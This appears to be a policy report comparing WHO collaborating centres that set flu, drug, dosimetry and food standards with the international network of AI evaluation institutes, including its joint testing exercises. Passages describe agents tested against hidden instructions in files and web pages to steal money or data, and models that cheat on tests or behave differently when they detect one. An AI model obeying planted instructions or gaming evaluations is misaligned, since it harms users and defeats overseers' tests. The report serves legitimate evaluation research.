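WHO holds the meetings in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. The advisers are the heads or senior experts of the collaborating centres and of the "essential regulatory laboratories", government laboratories that help manufacturers measure the strength of their vaccines. There were nine advisers in February 2026. Scientists from national laboratories, universities and animal health bodies attend as observers, and there were 32 of them at an earlier meeting, according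 to CDC slides.

According to Ampofo and colleagues, advisers considering a change of vaccine strain ask whether a distinct new variant has appeared, whether it is spreading and causing outbreaks, whether antibodies from the current vaccine work less well against it, and whether a suitable virus is available for making a vaccine. A variant that is the right choice scientifically can therefore be unusable, for example because it grows badly in the hens' eggs that many manufacturers use.

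This need for usable viruses ties the centres to the industry. According to WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), four of the nine advisers declared that vaccine makers or a drug industry federation had funded their units. Some of the money paid for growing viruses in eggs or cells as possible vaccine strains. WHO decided that these interests did not conflict with the meeting's purpose, disclosed them to the other participants and let all four advise. WHO has a rule against company money for normative work, so it presumably regards growing the viruses as a separate laboratory service. The companies that pay for this service gain from a strain they can grow, but they gain little from a vaccine that does not work.

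WHO's recommendation is not binding, and national or regional authorities approve the vaccines. WHO published its recommendation for the 2026–27 northern winter on 27 February 2026. On 12 March, weeks after the United States left WHO, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously endorsed the recommendation, according to *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The final decision lay with the FDA's commissioner. The FDA's *Influenza Vaccine Composition for the 2026-2027 U.S. Influenza Season* (2026) confirms that the agency passed the recommendations on to manufacturers.

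The European Union took two weeks longer. Experts from its member states heard a presentation by the London collaborating centre and agreed to follow WHO, according to *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. The EMA document goes further than WHO's by naming the specific viruses manufacturers may use, and it allows materials tested by the American laboratories.

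These shared materials help to explain why regulators seldom depart from the recommended strains. Laboratories in the network develop high-yielding versions of the recommended viruses, and the collaborating centres check them before release. The regulatory laboratories then supply the reference materials that manufacturers need to measure a vaccine's strength. WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* describes both services as available on request to manufacturers worldwide. A regulator that chose a different strain would have to arrange all this itself in the roughly six months before vaccination starts.

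Regulators and manufacturers can still be slow to follow WHO's advice. Nobody has confirmed a case of B/Yamagata flu since March 2020, and WHO has advised since September 2023 that vaccines no longer need to include it. For 2026–27, EMA still had to specify which B/Yamagata viruses manufacturers could use in places that had not yet switched to vaccines without B/Yamagata.

### When the laboratories disagree

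The centres often get different results. Kondor gives the share of H3N2 viruses that each centre found to match particular vaccine strains. H3N2 is the most changeable of the current types. WHO recommends separate strains for vaccines grown in cells and vaccines grown in eggs.

| Centre | 2025–26 northern vaccine (cell strain) | 2026 southern vaccine (cell strain) | 2026 southern vaccine (egg strain) |
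|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 9% | 76% | 85% |
| Beijing | 43% | 72% | 22% |
| London | 18% | 39% | 44% |
| Melbourne | 9% | 88% | 81% |
| Tokyo | 11% | 92% | 88% |
| All five | 27% | 79% | 53% |

Some of these differences arise because the centres receive viruses from different countries, but the figures do not show how much is due to the viruses and how much to the laboratories. Beijing tested nearly half of all the viruses in the first column, and without its results the match would be 10% instead of 27%.

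Results also depend on the choice of test. The London centre found that 39% of viruses matched the southern cell strain in the clumping test, but 84% matched in a test of whether antibodies stop the virus from infecting cells. It ran the second test on only a third as many viruses. AI safety institutes should expect disagreements at least this large, since flu laboratories have had decades to standardise their methods.

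The centres use common reference materials to make their figures more comparable, check whether viruses that behave differently also differ genetically, and use the infection test to clarify odd results from the clumping test. The advisers then agree on one recommendation. WHO does not average the results or let the largest laboratory decide. Its report on the February 2026 meeting does not record who argued for what, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

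If the evidence is unclear, the advisers can wait. In February 2019 they chose the other strains but postponed the H3N2 decision for a month because several variants were spreading at once. CIDRAP reported that they had done this only once before, in 2003. WHO warned countries that vaccine supplies could arrive two to four weeks late. The advisers then picked a virus from Kansas. The extra month did not help in China, at least, where only 7% of H3N2 viruses in 2019–20 matched the strain for egg-based vaccines and 11% matched the one for cell-based vaccines.

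### How well the strains have matched

Ampofo and colleagues, writing for WHO, claimed that the recommended strains closely matched the viruses that later circulated, with very few exceptions. More detailed studies suggest this is true of some types of flu but not of H3N2.

*Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of Chinese test results, from October 2015 to October 2025. On average, 96% of H1N1 viruses matched the recommended strain, compared with 64% of B/Victoria viruses and 59% of H3N2 viruses. For H3N2, 70% matched the strains for cell-based vaccines and 48% matched those for egg-based vaccines. The results come from one country, and the researchers work at the institute that hosts the Beijing centre. In 2025–26 that centre found a much closer match with the northern-hemisphere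 vaccine than the other centres did, so the Chinese figures may not hold elsewhere.

An older study, *Frequent Genetic Mismatch between Vaccine Strains and Circulating Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, compared genes instead of antibodies. In Hong Kong between 1996 and 2012, all the H3N2 viruses closely matched the vaccine in only two of 34 seasons, and more than half did in only seven. But a vaccine can still protect people against a genetically different virus.

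A vaccine can still protect people when it matches the virus poorly in laboratory tests. Researchers noticed a new H3N2 variant, subclade K, in October 2025, when the northern hemisphere's vaccines were already in clinics. Kondor's figures show that those vaccines matched it badly. Yet in Canada they reduced the risk of needing a doctor's visit for subclade K by 37%, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*. A Canadian researcher said that protection against H3N2 had not been much better in earlier years.

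Most of the failures seem to come from having to choose strains so early. *FluEvoFormer*, a 2026 paper on a model that ranks possible vaccine strains, compared the model's picks with past recommendations over ten seasons. On the paper's measure of coverage, the model did better in nine seasons for H3N2 and seven for H1N1, but the average gains were small, about 0.04 and 0.02 on a scale where a past H3N2 choice scored 0.66. If the measure is sound, the advisers were already choosing fairly well from the strains available. Making vaccines faster would probably help more than improving the committee.

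In September 2026 the advisers kept the same strains for the 2027 southern season, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. So by then they had seen no reason to replace February's choice, though the northern winter will be a harder test of it.

### Counting medicines from Oslo

The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology, part of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health in Oslo, maintains a standard that involves no laboratory work. The centre gives medicines codes that show which part of the body they act on, what they treat and what they contain. The code for metformin, a common diabetes drug, is A10BA02. The centre also sets a "defined daily dose" for most drugs, which is the assumed average daily amount for an adult taking the drug for its main purpose.

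These units let researchers compare countries that sell different brands and tablet sizes. The defined daily dose of metformin is 2 grams. If a country of five million people uses 36.5 tonnes of it in a year, that is 18.25 million daily doses, or ten doses per 1,000 people per day.

Norwegian researchers developed the ATC/DDD system, which classifies drugs and measures their use, in the 1970s from a classification that drug companies used for market research. WHO's European office recommended it in 1981, and the next year WHO designated the Oslo centre, which the Norwegian government still funds. People were already using the system when WHO decided in 1996 to promote it as a worldwide standard.

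New codes usually begin with a request from a manufacturer, regulator or researcher. The centre prepares a proposal, and an international expert group appointed by WHO decides on it at one of its two yearly meetings. The centre then publishes the decision as temporary so that anyone can object before a deadline. If anyone objects, the experts reconsider the decision at their next meeting. Otherwise the new code goes into the following January's index.

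A decision in Oslo can change a country's drug statistics. In 2019 the defined daily dose of amoxicillin, a widely used antibiotic, rose from 1 gram to 1.5 grams for oral forms. If a country kept using the same amount, its reported use would have fallen by a third unless its statisticians recalculated the earlier years. The centre warns against using its units to set drug prices, because they are units of measurement and may differ from the doses doctors prescribe.

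### Radiation doses

Hospitals that treat cancer with radiation need a common method for working out the dose a machine delivers. The IAEA publishes one in its codes of practice, the main one dating from 2000 with a revision in 2024. The physicist places a small radiation detector in a tank of water and calculates:

dose = reading × calibration factor × beam correction

The calibration factor comes from a standards laboratory that has tested that particular detector. The beam correction allows for the difference between the laboratory's radiation and the hospital's. For example, if the detector collects 18.6 units of charge, with a calibration factor of 0.054 gray per unit (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose) and a correction of 0.99, the dose is about 0.99 gray.

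Scientists from standards laboratories and hospitals wrote the code for the IAEA, which cannot require hospitals to use it. The code reaches hospitals mainly through the national dosimetry laboratories that calibrate their detectors, because each calibration factor is meant for a particular method of calculation. National regulators and professional societies can also recommend or require the code.

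Some countries prefer their own codes. The United States and Canada follow one from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, and Britain has another. For the most common X-ray beams, the American and IAEA methods usually give results within about 1% of each other, because both start from the same kind of calibration. Physicists can therefore use several codes, which would be much harder if each country also defined dose differently.

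### Food standards and trade

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards, including limits on additives, pesticides and residues of veterinary drugs. FAO and WHO set up its governing body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in the early 1960s, and almost every country is now a member.

A centre's measurements affect a standard only after independent experts and then government delegates have considered them. WHO's collaborating centres and other national institutions supply many of the measurements of what is in food. FAO and WHO appoint the experts, who serve in a personal capacity, to estimate how much of a substance people can safely consume. A Codex committee of government delegates uses their advice to draft a limit. Governments comment on the draft, usually in two rounds, and the Commission adopts the final version, by consensus if possible and otherwise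 by majority vote.

Codex standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them force. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1995 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes they are lawful. A country can set a stricter rule, but it has to defend that rule with a scientific risk assessment if an exporter's government complains.

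The European Union lost such a case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO judges said that Codex limits were not binding in themselves, but found that the EU had not backed its ban with an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban even after the WTO allowed the United States in 1999 to impose extra duties on European goods worth US$116.8 million a year. The threat of such duties has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body was left with too few judges to hear appeals.

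### Centres that train and publish

Most centres have no such route from their work to a rule. In the Pan American survey, 53% of centres had done no research at PAHO's request in four years, 36% had completed between one and five projects, and about one in nine had completed more. The survey mostly left out centres started by WHO, which PAHO suspected did more research.

Publishing was far more common, at 55% of centres, but PAHO had not specifically requested many of the publications. PAHO said they gave scientific support to its policies on subjects such as tobacco and Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. A paper can influence a policy, but nobody has to act on it, and it is hard to find out whether anyone did.

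These centres are still useful. A centre that trains nurses is doing what WHO asked. A few centres also supply tools that, like the Oslo classification, other people use routinely. A hospital in Boston, for example, develops WHONET, a program that laboratories use to record drug-resistant infections and report them to national authorities.

### What the influential cases have in common

Four features recur in the cases that produced standards.

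| | Flu strains | Drug classification | Dosimetry code | Codex limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring decision | What to put in the next vaccine | How to code new drugs | How to set each machine's dose | Which limits to adopt |
| Named user | Regulators, vaccine makers | Statisticians, drug companies | Hospital physicists | Governments, food exporters |
| Common method | Antibody tests | One unit per drug | One formula | Set steps for assessing risk |
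| Shared materials | Viruses and reagents | Public index | Calibrated detectors | Pooled data on food |

The list comes from successful cases, so it cannot show how many centres had the same features and achieved little. It also seems that users must face the same decision repeatedly, but the standard itself can stay the same for years. For example, hospitals need the IAEA's dosimetry code all the time, though the agency revises it only once in a couple of decades.

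A centre can get its text adopted without most of the features on the list. WHO published the opioid guideline that the Wisconsin centre wrote for it. The guideline had a named user (governments reviewing their drug laws) but no recurring decision, common measurements or shared materials. The recurring decision may still matter most, because it exposes mistakes. A poorly chosen flu vaccine strain shows up in the next season's tests, while WHO left its later opioid guidance, which built on the Wisconsin text, in place for eight years.

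Ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, shows that the four features are not enough either. At Codex's request, FAO and WHO experts assessed it using their usual method and found a level of residue they considered safe. The Codex Commission adopted limits in 2012 by 69 votes to 67, but the EU and China kept their bans. The experts' finding could not settle the matter because countries that exported treated meat wanted the standard and many importers did not. With flu, nearly every government wants the same thing from the centres, an effective vaccine.

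Governments are unlikely to agree as easily about AI models, because a few of them have large AI companies to protect. They might still agree on a unit or a test method before agreeing on how much risk to accept, as they did with drug statistics. An AI network would also need a decision that regularly depended on its results, such as whether a government agency may start using a new model. Without such a decision, the network would probably end up like the centres whose papers PAHO had not asked for.

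## What does the network of national AI safety institutes do now?

Members of the network of national AI safety institutes have spent two years mostly comparing methods for testing AI models and writing advice on them. Groups of members have also tested the same models together, but no member has to accept another's results. No regular decision yet depends on the network's results.

### How the network developed

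Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 and agreed to work together the following April. In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit. Its founding text, the Seoul Statement, set no specific goals or mechanisms, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement suggested only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together.

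Italy and Germany signed the statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being. France, Kenya and Australia had not yet announced institutes of their own, so members evidently did not have to be able to test models. The members' technical experts first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November.

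In 2025 the US institute and the international network both dropped "safety" from their names. The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The network's members changed its name in December, at a meeting in San Diego that the American centre hosted. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American preferences may also have played a part, but the announcement does not mention them.

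In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions about AI evaluation. They met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. They plan to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The biggest change since then has been at the American centre, which has moved closer to the White House.

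### Who belongs and who runs it

No treaty binds the ten members, and no international body has designated them. Britain became "Network Coordinator" in December 2025, a role in which it leads the drafting of guidance but has no announced power over the others. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this as Britain's role "in 2026", so another member may take over, but the members have not said how they would choose the next coordinator.

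The members have not announced a secretariat, a common budget or a procedure for joining. Each government presumably pays for its own staff and travel. Meeting alongside big research conferences probably keeps costs down and brings in outside experts. The list of members was the same in July 2026 as in November 2024.

India and China are not members of the network. India's absence does not seem to reflect hostility, since it set up an AI safety institute in 2025 and hosted the February 2026 AI summit where the members planned to meet.

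Admitting China would be harder, because the United States would probably oppose its application. The American centre's tasks include testing the systems of "adversaries" for hidden flaws and foreign influence, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also wants its work in the network to "counter authoritarian influence". The network has no published rules on joining, so outsiders cannot tell whether American opposition would be enough to keep China out.

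### What the members agree on

Most of the points agreed in February are general. Evaluators should know why they are running a test, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for errors and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

In July, three members published their own answers to three of the harder questions that were still open, the AI Security Institute reported. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. France's institute recommended that evaluators with little money first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with cheap tests to see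 whether a closer look is worthwhile. Each paper gives the views of only one institute, and the members have still not agreed on how flexible a standard template for test reports should be.

The institutes' longest statement of their common view is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. The network wrote it for "third-party evaluators", organisations that test models made by others, and partly with newcomers in mind. It covers only existing automated tests, in which a program (often another AI model) marks the answers.

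Under the guidance, an evaluator first defines exactly what it wants to measure and then looks for a suitable test. A test may be too easy to show differences between the best models, or a model may have seen the questions during training. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the second risk.

The most detailed advice is on elicitation. An evaluator can often raise a model's score by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer. But if it makes these adjustments on the same questions that it uses for the final result, the score will be too high. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. They recommend dividing the questions into three groups, for example:

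- 5 of 200 questions for a first look at how the model responds
- 145 for adjusting the instructions and settings
- 50 for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until the adjustments are finished.

Fifty questions give an imprecise result. If a model answered 60% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The members describe the proportions as a rule of thumb and note that the number of questions matters more.

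Evaluators should also keep full records and read the model's answers as well as its score. A model may cheat by finding the answers online or in files left in the test environment. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the members warn that it can detect one without any mention of it in its output.

Careful evaluators who follow the network's guidance could still get different scores for the same model. The members want everyone to mark answers the same way, but they let evaluators choose different instructions and settings for each model, depending on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the instructions to that model. Shared software may do more to make results consistent. The guidance recommends Inspect, the British institute's free testing program, and Moonshot, a similar one from Singapore, because they reduce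 coding errors and make it easier for others to repeat a test.

The members' guidance leaves out much of what worries governments most, including tests of AI agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave badly, and studies of whether it makes people better at a dangerous task. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. Interpreting results would bring the members close to normative work. The members agreed in February that language and culture matter, but the guidance has no instructions for testing a model in languages such as Swahili or Korean.

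The guidance is voluntary. The network's members phrased it as what evaluators "should" do, and they do not ask anyone to report whether they followed it. It may have some indirect force in the European Union, whose code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires tests to be valid and reproducible. Signing the code is also voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with EU law.

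### Four institutes compared

The members differ greatly in money and legal power, as four of them show.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (now CAISSI) | Singapore AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million a year | US$10 million a year | S$50 million for its parent centre, from 2022 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No official figure | No official figure | Over 125 in 2025, for all its work |
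| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements | Cooperation with developers | AI Act, with power to fine |
| Unreleased models | Agreements with the major developers | Yes, sometimes with safeguards removed | Little public information | The law mainly covers models on the EU market |

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. DSIT set aside £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, so its budget will fall in real terms. DSIT also promotes Britain's technology industry, much as the agriculture ministry was responsible for both farming and food safety at the time of BSE.

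Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, so the institute resembles a typical WHO collaborating centre more than the others do. The S$50 million was for research on digital trust in general, before the centre took on AI safety, so the figure is a poor guide to what the institute spends on tests. Singapore has also become a meeting place for the field. A 2026 factsheet from its digital ministry (MDDI), *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit*, includes plans to host a second international scientific exchange on AI safety that year.

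The EU AI Office is the only one of the four that is also a regulator, which gives it the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, have the Office evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026. The Office's staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, but it has to buy some of the expertise that Britain employs directly. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with safety testing.

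### The American centre and American interests

The US centre is influential in the network despite its small budget. It has US$10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The network's members based their guidance on an American draft and refer evaluators to that draft throughout for further detail.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre's part in the network should help to promote practices that "reflect American values", and that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". It also promises support for approaches based on excellent measurement science. These aims can coincide,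 since American companies benefit from sound tests that other countries accept.

They conflict more easily in dealings with the EU. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The EU AI Office regulates the models of companies that are nearly all American, so one member of the network is responsible for enforcing rules that another is supposed to resist. Before the Trump administration's policy, CSIS argued in 2024 that working alongside the AI Office would let the United States influence European requirements. An FAO centre that took a government's instructions about its work for FAO would be breaking its terms, but the network has no such terms.

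The centre has also been unstable. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

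That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a news report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

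Critics fear that the centre might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. No altered result has come to light, but one would be hard to find because the centre has stopped publishing its research and its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Six months earlier, the centre had agreed with the other members that evaluators should make their tests transparent.

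The centre's legal position is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Until Congress passes such a law, a president or commerce secretary can fairly easily change the centre's name, leadership and purpose.

### What the institutes need from developers

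In Britain and the United States, access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers. The American centre signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration later renamed the centre, which has also renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

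NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. That total is not directly comparable with the 30 models that Britain's institute has evaluated, because one model can go through several evaluations.

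Developers often give the American centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because they learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons when safeguards block its answers. The centre can also run tests in classified settings, which protects dangerous findings but limits what it can share with the other members.

The developers also supply much of the computing. An institute that tests a closed model usually sends its questions to the company's servers, and the company may run a version that performs worse than the one customers will get. The guidance recommends checking for this by comparing results on a few questions with the developer's scores or other published results. For an unreleased model, the developer's scores may be the only ones available. The guidance also suggests starting with only two to five questions, which is too few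 to reveal anything except a serious fault.

The institutes depend less directly on AI companies for staff. They recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies, and some have opened offices in San Francisco to be near them. Companies also contribute to the American government's guidance through a NIST-run consortium that had more than 200 member organisations in 2024, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. NIST has since renamed the consortium, given it the task of supporting AI innovation and adoption, and invited more organisations to join.

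The companies have become some of the American centre's most useful political supporters. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress in 2024 to establish it in law, and OpenAI has since urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding. More money could help the centre run better tests and rely less on the companies for computing, but part of its budget would result from lobbying by firms whose models it examines.

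Developers have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The American centre could assess GLM-5.2 without an agreement because Z.ai had released the model's weights, and any institute with enough computing power could do the same. The tester then has to run the model itself, and the guidance warns that setup errors can weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in its overall score. An institute also gets such a model only once it is public, which is too late to advise against releasing it.

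## Can the institutes reproduce one another's test results?

Three institutes got nearly the same result on an easy mathematics test, but only after comparing their code and correcting a mistake. On a reading test, their scores differed by more than nine points because they had instructed the model differently. For tests of more worrying abilities, such as hacking, the AI institutes' network has reported pooled results, not each institute's scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three joint testing exercises that the network has published.

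### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that each institute could run itself. Between them, they used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it.

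| Score (%) | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The model got about ten in every hundred mathematics questions wrong in Singapore's first test and fewer than four in the American one, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their programs picked out the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's answers. If a limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, the program finds no answer and marks the question wrong.

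The reading test scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the wording. The model would have looked noticeably weaker to a government that saw only the British score than to one that saw only the American score.

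The members knew the mathematics and reading tests were too easy for leading models, and chose them to practise working together. The result is encouraging evidence that they can find mistakes, but it doesn't show much about whether they would agree on a difficult test.

### The same questions in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to risky requests in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of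 the set.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people at the institutes who knew the language marked the same answers. By the human marks, one of the two tested models answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English.

Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using the same settings but slightly different computing arrangements. These repeats were the closest to a test of reproducibility, but the main findings do not give the original and repeated scores side by side.

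The automated grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. Rates like these can hide how many harmful answers the grader misses. Japan's institute published a breakdown for 400 prompts, in which the grader and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability on only 10% of one model's answers and 5% of the other's. Yet the grader missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers (40 of 81) and nearly two thirds of the second's (19 of 30). It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Across the exercise, it often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

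Human reviewers were not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Small differences in translation also changed what a prompt tested. The English version of one prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". Differences in national law had the same effect. Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request for the text of *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright there. In Britain, copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the same answer could still be a violation.

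The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by Britain. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that members tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time they agreed on the instructions beforehand and all used Britain's Inspect software, which made the results quicker to review.

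### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, did not. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the third exercise into two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a file reader. Some tasks were criminal requests. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. An agent passed if it behaved safely, which in the harmless tasks meant ignoring the hidden instruction and still doing the work. Human graders judged that the two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

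Two other models graded the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The figures based on human marks also vary somewhat. The report's chapter on Farsi gives the first agent's pass rate in English as 57%, while the chapter on French gives 60%.

A high pass rate could also mislead. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that this was because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

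Britain led the cybersecurity part, working with Australia and the EU AI Office. They ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking puzzles. They began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard instructions, the models solved roughly 68% and 57% of Intercode but only about 10% and 8% of Cybench.

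Most other changes mattered less than the testers had expected. When they removed one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually worked around it with another. Doubling the limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But raising one model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut its average Intercode score by about 39%. The report's list of key findings attributes this drop to the wrong model.

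Seah and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other models. A more capable model might make good use of a larger token budget, and the same limit would then hide part of its ability.

### Which institutes ran the models

To reproduce a result, an institute must run the test itself, and taking part in a joint exercise does not prove that it can. Adan and colleagues found documented cases of eight members running models, but no such cases for Canada or Kenya. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Canada had a similar role despite being wealthier, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The published records do not show whether the two institutes were unable to run the models or had agreed to do other work.

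Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise. This would also give outsiders better evidence of what each institute can do without help.

### How two competent teams get different scores

When two institutes test how well the same model can break into computer systems, their results can diverge at almost every stage.

Two institutes testing the same model may not be running identical copies of it. Llama-3.1 405B consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision. A team with less computing power may round them, which saves memory but can change the model's answers. A team that uses a company's servers may not know whether the company has rounded the numbers. Even with the randomness turned off, the model can give different answers to the same question, partly because servers process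 many requests together.

**The instructions.** Differences in wording and worked examples were enough to separate the three institutes' reading scores.

An agent's performance depends partly on its "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and passes information back to it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where higher values mean closer agreement, scores ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so on some tests the choice of scaffold can largely determine which model ranks highest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of six models, found that the scaffold's effect on safety scores also varied by benchmark. An institute therefore cannot measure its scaffold's effect once and subtract it from every later result.

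Two teams may get different results if one stops an agent after an hour or a million tokens and the other lets it continue. Extra tokens barely helped the two models in the third exercise, but the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already found that a limit on output had lowered a score.

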